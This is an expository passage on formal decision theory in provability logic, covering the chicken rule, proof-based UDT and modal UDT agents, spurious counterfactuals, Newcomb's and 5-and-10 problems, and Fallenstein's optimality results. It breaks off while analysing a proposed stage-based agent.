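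The ranks give a quick way to find the agent's choice in a universe that simply assigns a utility to each action. At rank 0 all actions are closed, and the agent takes one of them. At rank 1 that action is open, because PA can no longer prove that the agent avoids it, while all the others are still closed. If the agent takes a different action at rank 1, that action is also open at rank 2, and so on. Once the agent takes an action that is already open, the same actions are open at the next rank, so it takes the same action at every higher rank, and hence in reality.

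If this happens while some action c is still closed, the agent has chosen without any information about c's value. Even if the universe were changed so that c had the highest value, the agent still wouldn't take it. An agent that gets the best result in all universes of this kind must therefore take a closed action whenever there is one, and otherwise take the open action with the highest value. Its only freedom is that it may use the values of the open actions to choose which closed action to take. So every such agent in effect follows the chicken rule, however its program is written.

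The argument assumes that utilities have no upper limit and that the agent halts on every pattern of answers, even patterns that never occur. Some agent that violates the second assumption might do equally well. Transparency is a bigger restriction, because if U contains another agent with an oracle, PA often can't prove what any action leads to. PA can't rule out that the other agent's oracle answers yes to every question.

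### The rule in its original form

Slepnev and Nesov's agent, from *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, searches for proofs in a formal theory S, which can be PA. It works in three steps:

1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "A()=a → U()=u". If there is none for some a, "break down and cry".
3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

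The first step is the chicken rule, so called because the agent is "playing chicken with the universe". Nesov had stated it some months earlier, for agents without oracles, as an instruction to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares the chicken rule with the usual proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Given a supposed universal predictor, one can write a program that simulates the predictor to get its prediction about that program, then does the opposite. The same method works against a limited predictor if the agent can compute its prediction. Here the predictor is the agent's own theory, S. Because S is sound, it never proves a prediction that the agent would contradict.

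### Newcomb's problem in two lemmas

The proof that this agent solves Newcomb's problem, by taking only the second box (action 1), has two parts.

The first lemma is that S proves "A()=1 → U()=1,000,000" and "A()=2 → U()=1,000", which, as before, follow from the text of U alone.

The second lemma is that S proves no other utility for either action. If S proved "A()=1 → U()=42", then by the first lemma it would also prove A()≠1. The agent's first step would find that proof and the agent would take action 1, making A()≠1 false. This can't happen if S is sound.

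Step 2 therefore finds only 1,000,000 and 1,000, and step 3 returns action 1. The order in which the agent looks for utilities no longer matters, because there is only one to find for each action. The agent needs neither a limit on proof length nor a way to tell serious counterfactuals from silly ones. Slepnev points out that this defines the best action relative to S, because the agent returns whichever action S proves to be optimal, if there is one.

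### Soundness, consistency and what S can't prove

The second lemma relies on S being sound. Whether consistency would be enough depends on the order in which step 1 checks the actions, as readers of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* worked out in the comments.

If S is consistent, it can't prove A()≠a for the action a that the agent checks first. If it did, S would also prove that such a proof exists, and therefore that the agent's first check succeeds and A()=a, which is a contradiction. Consistency may not rule out a proof of A()≠b for the second action b. The agent reaches its second check only if the first finds nothing, and a consistent S can't prove that a search of its own theorems finds nothing. So if S proves A()≠b, the agent takes b, but S may be unable to prove that it does. In that case, S has proved something false without contradicting itself.

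A consistent theory can mislead the agent in this way. Let S be PA with the false axiom □⊥, and let the agent in Newcomb's problem check action 1 first. S proves, falsely, that S is inconsistent and that S therefore proves every statement, including A()≠1. S then proves that the agent's first check finds a proof and that the agent takes action 1, so S proves A()≠2. In fact S is consistent and doesn't prove A()≠1. The agent's first check finds no proof, but its second finds the proof of A()≠2, so the agent takes both boxes and gets 1,000.

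The proof doesn't need full soundness, though. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* writes a two-action agent as a formula of arithmetic and shows that the rule never applies if PA+1 is consistent. The ranks extend this result to n actions. At rank 0 the agent takes the action it checks first, at rank 1 the one it checks second, and so on through all n. From rank n on, it passes every check and compares utilities. PA+n is thus the first theory in the series to prove that the rule never applies.

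It also follows that S can't prove the second lemma, which states that certain sentences are unprovable in S, because S can never prove a statement of that kind. More directly, if S could prove both lemmas, it would prove that A()=1 and therefore that A()≠2, which would make the agent take both boxes.

The proof about the agent can use a different theory from the one the agent searches, which answers one reader's objection to the whole proof. The reader asked how a system that proves A()=1 along with the two utility statements could be sound, since it also proves A()≠2. If S is PA, the two lemmas can be proved in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which the agent never searches. If the agent searched ZFC, they would have to be proved outside ZFC.

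### Two alternatives to the rule

Taking an action because S proves the agent won't take it is odd, and another commenter suggested that the agent instead ignore such actions and choose the best of the rest. The reply was that S would then determine the choice regardless of what the actions are worth, and working through the ranks confirms this. At rank 0, S rules out every action, so the agent falls back on a default d. At rank 1, S rules out everything except d, so the agent takes d, and the same happens at every higher rank, whatever the utilities are.

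*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* gives a better replacement. The agent spends a fixed time searching for proofs of "A()=a → U()≥u", where u is a rational number, and takes the action with the highest lower bound it has found. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search proves that taking only the second box (action 1) yields at least a million, so the agent takes some action with a proven bound of at least a million. Because the theory is sound, that action does yield at least a million, so it must be action 1, the only one that pays that much.

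The post proposed using lower bounds because even a halting oracle can't always tell whether two real numbers are equal, so an agent with real-valued utilities may be unable to carry out step 3. The method also contains a hidden chicken rule. If the theory proved A()≠a, it could also prove huge lower bounds for a, which would lead the agent to take a. A commenter suggested bounding each utility from both sides, but this loses the protection. If the theory quickly proves A()≠1, it can also prove that action 1 yields exactly 0, and the agent takes both boxes. The agent with lower bounds still needs a time limit, which the oracle was meant to remove. A search that tries the best outcome first needs no limit and has the chicken rule built in.

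### Ignorance of one's own choice

The chicken rule leaves S unable to prove which action the agent takes, or even that the agent avoids any particular action. Benson-Tilsen dislikes this self-ignorance, but it is limited to S, the theory that the agent searches. For an agent with n actions in a simple universe, PA+n proves what the agent will do.

Nesov adds that the only facts the rule makes unprovable are unconditional ones. To cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents must each be able to prove that their own cooperation implies the other's, and the rule leaves such implications provable. In a comment, Nesov also proposes that an event is a good candidate for one the agent controls if it is unpredictable in itself but predictable given the agent's action. On this view, the agent loses nothing it could use, because it needs to know what follows from each action, not which action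 it will take.

The rule also ensures that S remains consistent when one adds "A()=a" for any action a, so each action has a consistent theory of its consequences. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* first took this to be a general method for constructing counterfactuals, then decided it was less interesting. Replacing A with an equivalent program that S can't analyze would give the same result, but only after one had found every place where U depends on A, which is most of the original problem. Some of these theories also imply that PA is inconsistent, which has strange effects if the universe depends on a proof search.

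*two issues with playing chicken with the universe* calls the rule a "hack" and calls for a definition of counterfactuals instead. "Hack" is a fair description of the rule's purpose, but the uniqueness argument shows that in transparent universes any such definition would have to lead to the same behaviour as the rule, at least for agents that learn about the universe only through utility statements.

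### Would the agent keep the rule?

Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether an agent that can edit its own program would delete the chicken rule. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that such an agent would delete any step that makes it try actions for reasons other than their expected value, and treats the chicken rule as an exploration step of this kind. The post also warns that an agent should never try some actions, such as launching a nuclear arsenal or overwriting its own program with random bits.

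This danger doesn't arise for a proof-based agent with a sound theory, because the chicken rule never applies. But the agent can't rule out the danger this way, since its theory doesn't prove that the rule never applies. A commenter on the post suggests a different reason for keeping the rule: the agent can see that dropping it would leave the agent unable to reason about the actions it doesn't take.

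The same commenter compares the decision to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. There the agent can see whether the second box is full, and how it would respond to a full or empty box affects which one it sees. Similarly, what the agent would do if it found a proof about its own action affects how well it can reason when it finds none. An agent that evaluates whole policies might therefore keep the rule, while one that considers only its present situation might not. Nobody in the discussion offers a proof either way.

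### Infinitely many actions

*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* gives its agent only two actions and leaves the case of infinitely many as an open question. The chicken rule still works in that case, because one query to a halting oracle determines whether a search through all proofs ever finds a proof of A()≠a for some action a. If S is sound, the search finds none. But the argument from consistency, which assumes less, no longer works. If the agent checks the actions in a fixed order, each further action adds a position at which the rule can apply, so no PA+n proves that it never applies.

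The other two steps are harder to extend. The agent would have to find infinitely many utilities, and there may be no highest one among them. A commenter on the post says that the decision can turn into a contest to name the biggest number. No decision rule can pick the best action if there is none, so this isn't a fault of the chicken rule.

### Agents that check their actions in different orders

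Slepnev's description of step 1 doesn't specify which action the agent checks first. The order makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, but a criticism published in 2013 showed that it matters a great deal when two such agents meet.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, if both agents check defection first, both defect at rank 0 and both cooperate at rank 1. From rank 2 on, each can prove that defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 2, so both cooperate. In the next case, agent A checks defection first and agent B checks cooperation first.

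| Rank | A | B | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | defects | cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and above | breaks down | breaks down | – | – |

At ranks 0 and 1, both agents follow the chicken rule and take opposite actions. At rank 2, each can therefore prove that defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 0, so both defect and get 1. Because defecting has now yielded different utilities at different ranks, PA cannot prove any utility for it from rank 3 on, and step 2 fails for both agents.

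The two programs differ only in a detail that looks irrelevant, but that difference prevents them from making any choice. The critic traced the failure to PA's inability to prove anything that is false in a world where PA is inconsistent. The agents' behaviour in such a world therefore limits what PA can prove about them in the real one. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* claims success in the Prisoner's Dilemma only for identical agents, and Slepnev concedes in the comments that he has no good solution for agents that differ. The uniqueness argument doesn't help here because the universe isn't transparent.

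### Actions with probability zero

An agent that assigns probabilities to logical statements can't condition on an action it is certain it won't take. The most direct counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action with probability 0. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning such probabilities, this rule may guarantee the action only an infinitesimal probability.

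The rule does work if there are only finitely many possible worlds. Let a world be an assignment of truth values to all sentences of arithmetic up to some length. Suppose the worlds that PA refutes within some fixed number of theorems have probability 0, and the rest are equally likely. PA is sound, so it doesn't refute the true assignment, and the action the agent actually takes has a positive probability. If some action had probability 0, the agent would take it, which is a contradiction. Every action therefore has a positive probability, and the agent can condition on it. The probability may still be tiny, and *Musings on Exploration* points out that dividing by a tiny probability magnifies any error in the estimate.

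A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed getting positive probabilities by imagining a small chance that a random program has replaced the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what happens to the predictor's copy of the agent. If one random program replaces both, an agent that takes only the second box still finds a million in it. If the replacements are independent and the unaltered agent takes both boxes, then taking only the second box most likely means that a random program replaced the agent but not the copy, which leaves the box empty. Slepnev objected that assuming a shared replacement was too strong and that assuming independent ones probably wouldn't work.

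*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes related problems with logical inductors, which set the probabilities of logical sentences through the bets of many traders, as a market sets prices. Suppose an agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly and always takes the note with the higher expected utility, conditional on taking it. A trader with most of the market's wealth can bet that taking the 10 would yield nothing. This bet makes the agent take the 5, which voids the bet. The trader therefore never loses money, and the agent keeps taking the 5 forever.

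The usual fix is for the agent to take any action whose probability falls below some small ε. Garrabrant regards this as the counterpart of the chicken rule, and with it the agent takes the 10 in all but a fraction ε of cases. Unlike the proof-based rule, this one sometimes applies, and the agent then takes the bad action, which could be disastrous.

Exploration can also mislead the agent about what an action leads to. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent's reward is proportional to the value of the note it takes plus 100 times the market's probability that it takes the 5. Reliably taking the 5 would score about 105, compared with about 10 for reliably taking the 10. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so on each occasion the probability is the same whichever note the agent takes, and the 10 looks better by 5. The agent learns to take the 10 and misses the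 larger reward. It likewise learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, because its random defections are unrelated to the opponent's predictions.

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Slepnev observes that agents with a halting oracle, or agents written in modal logic, don't need an explicit chicken rule. He suggests that the first of these problems comes from the approximation, not the ideal agent. Sam Eisenstat replies that provability methods can handle the 5-and-10 problem in the post. The problem stands in for harder ones, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

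## Trying the best outcome first

Slepnev's remark that agents written in modal logic need no explicit chicken rule refers to modal UDT, an agent that looks for a way to get the best outcome before it considers anything worse. It has a finite list of outcomes ranked from best to worst, a list of actions, and a default action. It uses a provability oracle as follows:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
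    for each action a, in list order:
        if PA proves "A()=a → U()=o":  return a
return the default action
```

Modal UDT acts on the first proof it finds. In a transparent universe, Benson-Tilsen's agent makes the same choices as modal UDT if each of its lists is ordered from highest utility to lowest and it breaks ties the same way. But modal UDT doesn't need a value for every action, so it can also act in universes where PA proves nothing useful about some actions.

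Soares and Fallenstein apply modal UDT to a blackmail problem. A researcher has the agent's source code and a virus that would cost each of them 150 million dollars unless the agent pays the researcher 100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if the code shows that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying, since 100 million is less than 150 million. Modal UDT lists the outcomes, in millions of dollars, as 0, −100 and −150. It first looks for a proof that paying leads to 0 and finds none. It then looks for a proof that refusing leads to 0. It finds one, because a researcher who foresees a refusal never releases the virus, and so the agent refuses.

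Soares and Fallenstein's explanation for the failure of the first search, that an agent that pays gets blackmailed, isn't quite complete. If PA proved that the agent refuses, it would also prove, vacuously, that paying leads to 0, and the agent would find that proof first. The order of the search prevents this.

### The chicken rule inside the search

Suppose PA proves A()≠a. Then PA proves "A()=a → U()=o" for every outcome o, including the best one. The agent looks for proofs about the best outcome first, so it takes a unless it has already found another action that provably leads there. Taking a would make A()≠a false, but PA is sound, so the agent must have found another action b first. It takes b and gets the best outcome o, because "A()=b → U()=o" is true.

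The agent thus follows the chicken rule unless it has already found a way to get the best outcome. In that case, it ignores any proof that it won't take action a.

In the comments on cousin_it's post, Slepnev says that the chicken rule "is gone now" and that he can't remember why it was needed. Benja Fallenstein replies that the 2011 agent looked for only one utility per action, so it could find a spurious low value and stop there. Modal UDT keeps considering each action until it has tried every outcome, starting with the best. If a spurious low value is provable, so is a spurious best value, and the search reaches the best value first. Fallenstein recalls learning of this implicit version of the rule from Will Sawin.

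### Slepnev's formula

With two actions and two outcomes, a single letter can stand for each choice. Let a be true if the agent takes the first action on its list, and let o be true if it gets the better outcome. cousin_it gives this formula for the agent:

F(a,o) = □(a→o) ∨ (□(a→¬o) ∧ ¬□(¬a→o))

The agent's action A is the fixed point of A ↔ F(A,O), where O is the outcome that the universe computes from A. The formula follows the four searches in order:

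1. If PA proves a→o, the agent takes the first action. This is the part before the ∨.
2. If not, but PA proves ¬a→o, it takes the second action. The clause ¬□(¬a→o) stops the formula from being true in this case.
3. If PA proves neither but does prove a→¬o, it takes the first action.
4. A proof of ¬a→¬o would make it take the second action. The second action is also the default, so the formula doesn't need to mention this search.

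In step 3, the agent takes an action because it has proved that the action leads to the worse outcome. It does this only after failing to find a proof that either action leads to the better one. With a longer list of outcomes, the same step lets the agent take an action that it can prove leads to the second-best outcome when it finds no proof that any action leads to the best.

The practice agent A ↔ □(A→O) lacks this step. The step makes no difference in the 5-and-10 problem, where step 1 or step 2 always finds a proof.

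Slepnev and Fallenstein extend the formula to more actions in different ways. Slepnev uses several letters and treats each assignment of truth values to them as an action, so two letters give four actions. Fallenstein uses one formula per action. The formula for action i is true if, for some outcome j, PA proves that i leads to j and proves no statement that comes earlier in the search. The default action's formula is also true if PA proves none of the statements in the search. PA can then prove that exactly one of these formulas is true, whatever the universe is like.

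### The 5-and-10 problem in both orders

The agent has two outcomes, 10 and 5, and may list either note first. In the table, "5 → 10" is short for "A()=5 → U()=10", and the other statement is shortened the same way.

| Rank | First proof, 5 listed first | Agent takes | First proof, 10 listed first | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 → 10 | the 5 | 10 → 10 | the 10 |
| 1 and above | 10 → 10 | the 10 | 10 → 10 | the 10 |

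Suppose the agent lists the 5 first. At rank 0 every search succeeds, so the agent acts on the first statement, "5 → 10", and takes the 5, which gets it 5. This makes "5 → 10" false at rank 0, so at every later rank PA fails to prove it. The next statement, "10 → 10", holds at every rank because it follows from the text of U. The agent therefore takes the 10 from rank 1 on, and hence in reality. Because the agent takes the 5 at rank 0 and the 10 at rank 1, PA can't prove that it avoids either one, so neither action has any spurious counterfactuals.

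If the agent lists the 10 first, its first search succeeds at every rank and it always takes the 10. PA proves this, so it also proves A()≠5 and therefore "A()=5 → U()=10". That statement seems wrong, since the note is worth 5 dollars, but it does no harm because the agent has already stopped searching.

These are the two cases worked out earlier for the practice agent. When the 10 comes first, O is A and the fixed point is ⊤. When the 5 comes first, O is ¬A and the fixed point is □⊥.

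The second order contradicted the original claim in Slepnev's post that the design makes spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein pointed out the exception in a comment and proposed instead that the agent gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals. This follows from the argument for the implicit chicken rule. If there is a spurious counterfactual, PA has proved that the agent avoids some action, which can happen only if the agent gets the best outcome on its list. Slepnev accepted the correction, and the post now claims only that spurious implications never lead to a suboptimal outcome. Another commenter concluded that only the "malignant" spurious counterfactuals need to be eliminated.

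Soares and Fallenstein state the stronger claim without the exception. They argue that if PA proved that the agent doesn't choose some policy, the algorithm would return that policy, which is a contradiction. They overlook that the search can stop at another policy first, as it does when the 10 comes first. This doesn't affect their conclusion that the agent chooses well.

They also derive the result from PA's consistency, but the result needs soundness. Suppose an agent has three actions worth 5, 1 and 10, listed in that order, and searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom □⊥. This theory is consistent, but it proves that every search succeeds and therefore that the agent takes the first action. Since it proves that the agent doesn't take the second action, it also proves that the second action leads to 10. It doesn't prove that the first action leads to 10, because it proves the correct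 value of 5. The agent finds the proof about the second action before it considers the third, so it takes the second action and gets 1.

Putting an unattainable outcome at the top of the list, like the ∞ entry in Benson-Tilsen's lists, removes the exception. In the 5-and-10 problem with the 10 listed first, PA then refutes neither action. The agent makes the same choice as before, but PA no longer proves which action it takes, and the first theory that does is PA+2.

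### Ties

When two actions lead to exactly the same outcome, modal UDT takes whichever comes first on its list. If both yield the best outcome, the first search succeeds at every rank, and PA proves that the agent never takes the other action. If both yield something worse, the agent switches briefly before settling on the first. For example, suppose O is false whatever the agent does, so both actions lead to the worse outcome. Slepnev's formula then reduces to □¬A ∨ ¬□A. At rank 0 the agent takes the first action. At rank 1 it takes the second, because the statement that the second action leads to the better outcome still holds vacuously. From rank 2 on it takes the first action again.

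The agent gets the same utility whichever tied action it takes, because each statement names the action it is about. If the agent proves "A()=a → U()=10" and takes action a, it makes the premise true, and since PA is sound, it gets 10. The same holds for b, so the order of the list affects only which action the agent takes. A statement such as "U()≥10" doesn't justify one action over another in this way, because it doesn't mention an action.

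Some ties are spurious. In the 5-and-10 problem, when the agent lists the 10 first, PA proves that both actions lead to 10, although only taking the 10 would. An agent that broke this tie in favour of the 5 would get 5 dollars less. If the agent listed the 5 first, this tie would not arise, because PA would no longer prove that the agent avoids the 5.

The same is true in general. Suppose the agent takes b, and a comes before b on the list. If PA proved A()≠a, the search would stop at "a leads to the best outcome" or earlier, before reaching any statement about b. The agent would then take a or an action listed before it, not b. Spurious counterfactuals can therefore exist only for actions listed after the one the agent takes, where they can't change its choice.

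### When modal UDT gets the best attainable outcome

Modal UDT can act only on what it can prove. Soares and Fallenstein list this as a drawback because PA may be too weak to prove the relevant statements, especially when other agents in the environment are also searching for proofs. In November 2014, Fallenstein showed that using a stronger theory is enough to overcome this drawback for a large class of fair problems.

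A decision problem in this setting is a universe with a gap for the agent's action. For each outcome j, it contains a formula P_j that states when the agent gets j, and PA proves that exactly one of these formulas is true. The problem is *provably extensional* if PA proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. In symbols, with a and b standing for the actions of the two agents, PA proves

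(a↔b) → (P_j(a)↔P_j(b)) for every j.

This condition is stronger than fairness because it requires PA to prove that the problem is fair. A problem meets the condition whenever the agent's action occurs only outside boxes.

For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome of an agent that takes i without any reasoning. In a provably extensional problem, every agent that takes i gets f(i), so the best outcome that any agent can get is the best of the f(i). The optimality theorem is as follows:

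**For every provably extensional problem, there is a number ℓ such that modal UDT gets the best attainable outcome if it searches PA+ℓ, or PA+n for any n greater than ℓ.**

Fallenstein's first version of the theorem used different axioms. Let φ be the sentence that lists the true outcome of every action, "action 1 leads to f(1), action 2 leads to f(2)", and so on, where each part is about an agent that simply takes that action. The agent searches PA with φ as an extra axiom. The proof has three steps:

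1. The extended theory proves "A()=i → U()=f(i)" for every action i. If the agent takes i, it takes the same action as the agent described in φ, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome.
2. The search therefore ends no later than the best attainable outcome, since the theory proves that some action leads there.
3. The search can't end earlier. If it did, the agent would take an action that the theory had proved to lead to something better. PA and φ are both true, so the agent would actually get that better outcome, but no agent can.

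The sentence φ is about agents that don't reason at all, so we can determine whether it is true without first knowing what modal UDT does. The third step also implicitly deals with spurious counterfactuals, because if the agent acts on a utility statement, that statement's premise is true, however the theory proved it.

The first version of the theorem was for agents with bounded proof searches. Fallenstein, Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved it during Easwaran's two-day visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

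### From a list of answers to a consistency axiom

An obvious objection to the first version is that φ tells the agent what each action leads to, so the agent only has to pick the best one. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, Fallenstein's follow-up post, adopts a commenter's suggestion to weaken this requirement by comparing modal UDT with a rival. If the theory in which modal UDT searches for proofs is sound and proves that the rival takes action i and gets outcome j, then modal UDT does at least as well as the rival.

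The proof resembles the earlier one. The theory can prove that if modal UDT takes i, it takes the same action as the rival and so gets j. The search therefore ends at this statement at the latest. If it ends sooner, the outcome it finds is at least as good as j, and the agent gets that outcome because the theory is sound. The theory only has to prove what one successful rival does and gets, not what every action leads to.

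A further simplification, which Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff worked out, removes the problem-specific axioms. The facts the agent needs, such as what a rival does or what a fixed action leads to, are modal sentences without free letters. Sasaki attributes to the logician George Boolos the result that every such sentence is equivalent to one built from the sentences □^k⊥ using only ordinary connectives. The reference entry *fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes the same fact in terms of ranks, saying that such a sentence holds either at finitely many ranks or at all but finitely many. A true sentence of this kind therefore fails at only finitely many ranks, and PA+ℓ proves it once ℓ is large enough.

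The ranks also show how large ℓ needs to be. A letterless sentence with boxes nested at most d deep keeps the same truth value from rank d on. So if the universe has boxes nested at most d deep, PA+d proves what each fixed action leads to. In the 5-and-10 problem, U has no boxes, so plain PA is enough. PA also proves what each action leads to in every transparent universe that is provably extensional, so it is enough there too.

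The commenter who described the simplification notes that the result about letterless sentences appears in Boolos's book. The same commenter reports that, according to Fallenstein's check, the optimality result should also hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

### A problem that PA gets wrong

A small example shows what the consistency axiom does. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 5 otherwise. Action 2 yields 10 if PA is inconsistent and 5 otherwise. PA is consistent, so action 1 is the right choice. The outcome doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its action, and the action occurs only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. The agent lists action 1 first.

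| Rank | Searching PA, the agent takes | It gets | Searching PA+1, the agent takes | It gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | 5 | action 1 | 5 |
| 1 | action 2 | 5 | action 1 | 10 |
| 2 | action 1 | 10 | action 1 | 10 |
| 3 and above | action 2 | 5 | action 1 | 10 |

The agent that searches PA ends up taking action 2 and getting 5. At ranks 0 and 1 it acts on vacuous proofs that an action leads to 10, and both statements are false at the rank where it acts on them. At rank 2 it can still prove that action 1 leads to 5, because it has taken action 1 only at rank 0, where it got 5. It therefore takes action 1, but this time it gets 10. Action 1 has then led to two different outcomes, so from rank 3 on the agent can't prove any outcome for it.

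The only proof left is that action 2 yields 5. PA can prove this because the agent never takes action 2 at rank 0, the only rank where PA is inconsistent. The result is true and not spurious. The agent takes action 2, even though 5 is a bad outcome, because it has no proof of what the other action yields.

PA+1 excludes rank 0, so it proves that action 1 yields 10, and the agent takes action 1 at every rank. The axiom that PA+1 adds to PA is the fact about the universe that the other agent lacked.

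If the agent lists action 2 first, it also chooses correctly with plain PA. It takes action 2 at ranks 0 and 1 and action 1 from rank 2 on, so PA proves that action 1 yields 10. List order is harmless when PA proves what every action leads to, but otherwise it can determine whether the agent succeeds. With a large enough ℓ, the order doesn't affect what the agent gets.

### What the theorem leaves open

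In the theorem, the choice of ℓ depends on the problem. No single ℓ works for all provably extensional problems, because for any version of modal UDT there is an "evil" problem that rewards every action except the one that version takes. The theorem doesn't cover universes whose outcome depends on whether PA proves something about the agent's action, unless PA can prove that the problem is still fair.

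Even where the theorem applies, "best attainable" means best among agents placed in the same universe. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, devised by Slepnev, in which this standard seems too weak. A human and an agent that can predict the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise neither receives anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so they write 9 and expect it to adapt. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1.

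If the human writes 9 whatever the agent is like, no agent can get more than 1 dollar, and modal UDT has done as well as possible. But if the human would have written a smaller number against an agent that was worse at predicting, the payoff depends on how the agent chooses and not only on what it writes, so the problem isn't fair and the theorem doesn't apply. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can leave an agent worse off.

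### Computing the agent's choice

The agent's proof searches require an oracle, so no program can carry them out in general. But if the universe is written in modal logic, a program can compute what the agent would do by working through the ranks, as in the tables above. It records the agent's action and the outcome at each rank. A search succeeds at a given rank if its statement held at every lower rank relevant to the theory.

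If an agent with m actions and n outcomes searches PA in a universe without boxes, its choice is settled by rank mn at the latest. There are mn statements, and each can change from provable to unprovable only once. If none changes from one rank to the next, the agent takes the same action at both ranks, and nothing changes afterwards. Boxes in the universe, or in the axiom of PA+ℓ, give the program more sentences to track but don't change the method.

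Barasz and colleagues had already checked their Prisoner's Dilemma results with a program of this kind, which two of them wrote. When Fallenstein described it in *A primer on provability logic*, it was unclear whether the techniques would carry over to UDT. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a theorem of provability logic is PSPACE-complete, so all known methods may take exponential time. Formulas without free letters are much easier, because one chain of ranks is enough to evaluate them.

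In February 2015, Fallenstein and Soares extended the program to modal UDT. Their Haskell code for the agent follows the algorithm almost exactly, with a loop over outcomes, a loop over actions inside it, and one test for provability. It takes ℓ, the universe and the default action as inputs, so one can change any of them and see what the agent does.

The program soon helped Fallenstein and Soares find a mistake in a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard. The proof was about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor searches for proofs. The program's answer contradicted their result, so they rechecked the proof.

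*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes the evaluator for the Prisoner's Dilemma as efficient enough to run tournaments between dozens of agents. It also notes the main limitation, which modal UDT shares. The calculation takes finite time, but the agents being modeled have unlimited time for their proof searches. Extending the results to agents with bounded searches requires separate proofs, which existed in 2022 only for some very simple interactions.

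The method also needs a finite list of outcomes. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Demski considers an agent that assigns a probability to every program its universe might be. Its expected utility can then take infinitely many values, so it can't try them all from the top down. Demski suggests a time-limited search for proven lower bounds on expected utility, the same remedy already described for real-valued utilities. This keeps the implicit chicken rule but brings back the time limit that the oracle had removed.

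## Giving each action its own stage

Ties do modal UDT no harm because every statement it acts on names an action. A comment on the forum post *a closer look at modal bargaining agents* proposes an agent that manages without the names. The agent has a list of pairs (a_1, u_1), (a_2, u_2) and so on, each consisting of an action and a utility, and it works through them in stages. At stage n it checks whether PA proves

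□^n(U()≥u_n) ∧ ¬□^(n−1)(U()≥u_n)

and returns a_n if so. The statement mentions only the utility. What should link it to a_n is the number n, which the comment calls the "time of decidability" of the statement. If a value becomes provable at time n and not before, the agent takes the action listed at stage n.

The commenter likes that "you don't even need to explicitly include the proposed action", but isn't sure that the rule works. They hadn't yet tried it in the model checker, a program that works out what modal agents do, and the post has no other comments in which someone might have tested it. The ranks make it possible to test the rule by hand. The tables and proofs that follow do this, and are not part of the original proposal.

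### What goes wrong without names

Suppose an agent drops the names and changes nothing else. At each stage, it searches for a PA proof that U() is at least the utility listed for that stage. It returns the action listed for the first stage where it finds a proof, or a default action if every stage fails. Its list is (a_1, 10), (a_2, 8), (a_1, 8). Action a_1 yields utility 8, while a_2 and the default yield 0.

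| Rank | Stages that succeed | Agent takes | It gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | a_1 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | a_2 | 0 |
| 2 and above | none | the default | 0 |

At rank 0, a_1 yields 8, so the statement U()≥8 holds there. Stage 2 wrongly attaches that statement to a_2, so at rank 1 the agent takes a_2 and gets nothing. From rank 2 on, PA can't prove any of the listed values. An agent without names needs some other way to match a value to the action that yields it.

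Programs that bargain with each other face a similar problem. Barasz and colleagues used provability logic to build agents that can cooperate without having the same source code and that never cooperate when the opponent defects. When several deals are possible, such agents must also settle on the same one. Fallenstein suggested that they agree on an order for the deals, and that each agent search PA+n for a proof of agreement on the nth deal, skipping any deal it finds unacceptable.

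A small example shows why the theory should change with the deal. Agent X finds deals 1 and 2 acceptable, but agent Y finds only deal 2 acceptable. Each agent goes through its acceptable deals in order and agrees to the first one it can prove the other agrees to.

| Rank | X, both searching PA | Y, both searching PA | X, using PA+n for deal n | Y, using PA+n for deal n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | deal 1 | deal 2 | deal 1 | deal 2 |
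| 1 | deal 2 | no deal | deal 1 | deal 2 |
| 2 | no deal | no deal | deal 2 | deal 2 |
| 3 and above | no deal | no deal | deal 2 | deal 2 |

When both agents search plain PA, X agrees to deal 1 at rank 0, so Y can never prove that X agrees to deal 2. With a separate theory for each deal, the mismatch at ranks 0 and 1 doesn't prevent agreement on deal 2, because provability in PA+2 doesn't depend on those ranks. Both agents can agree to deal 2 at rank 2, and each can prove at every later rank that the other does.

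The comment says that the proposed rule seems to satisfy "injectivity", a term from discussions of these bargaining agents. A map is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. One participant in those discussions wanted this to hold for the map from the time an agent settles on its output to the resulting outcome, so that the outcome would reveal the time, and the time would reveal which item on the list the agent had acted on. For the unnamed utility statements, this means that two different actions must not become provably good at the same time.

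### The literal rule never fires

Taken literally, the proposed rule never leads the agent to take an action from its list. From stage 2 on, PA would have to prove ¬□^(n−1)φ, where φ is U()≥u_n. This formula means that PA leaves some sentence unproved, and PA can't prove any statement of this kind.

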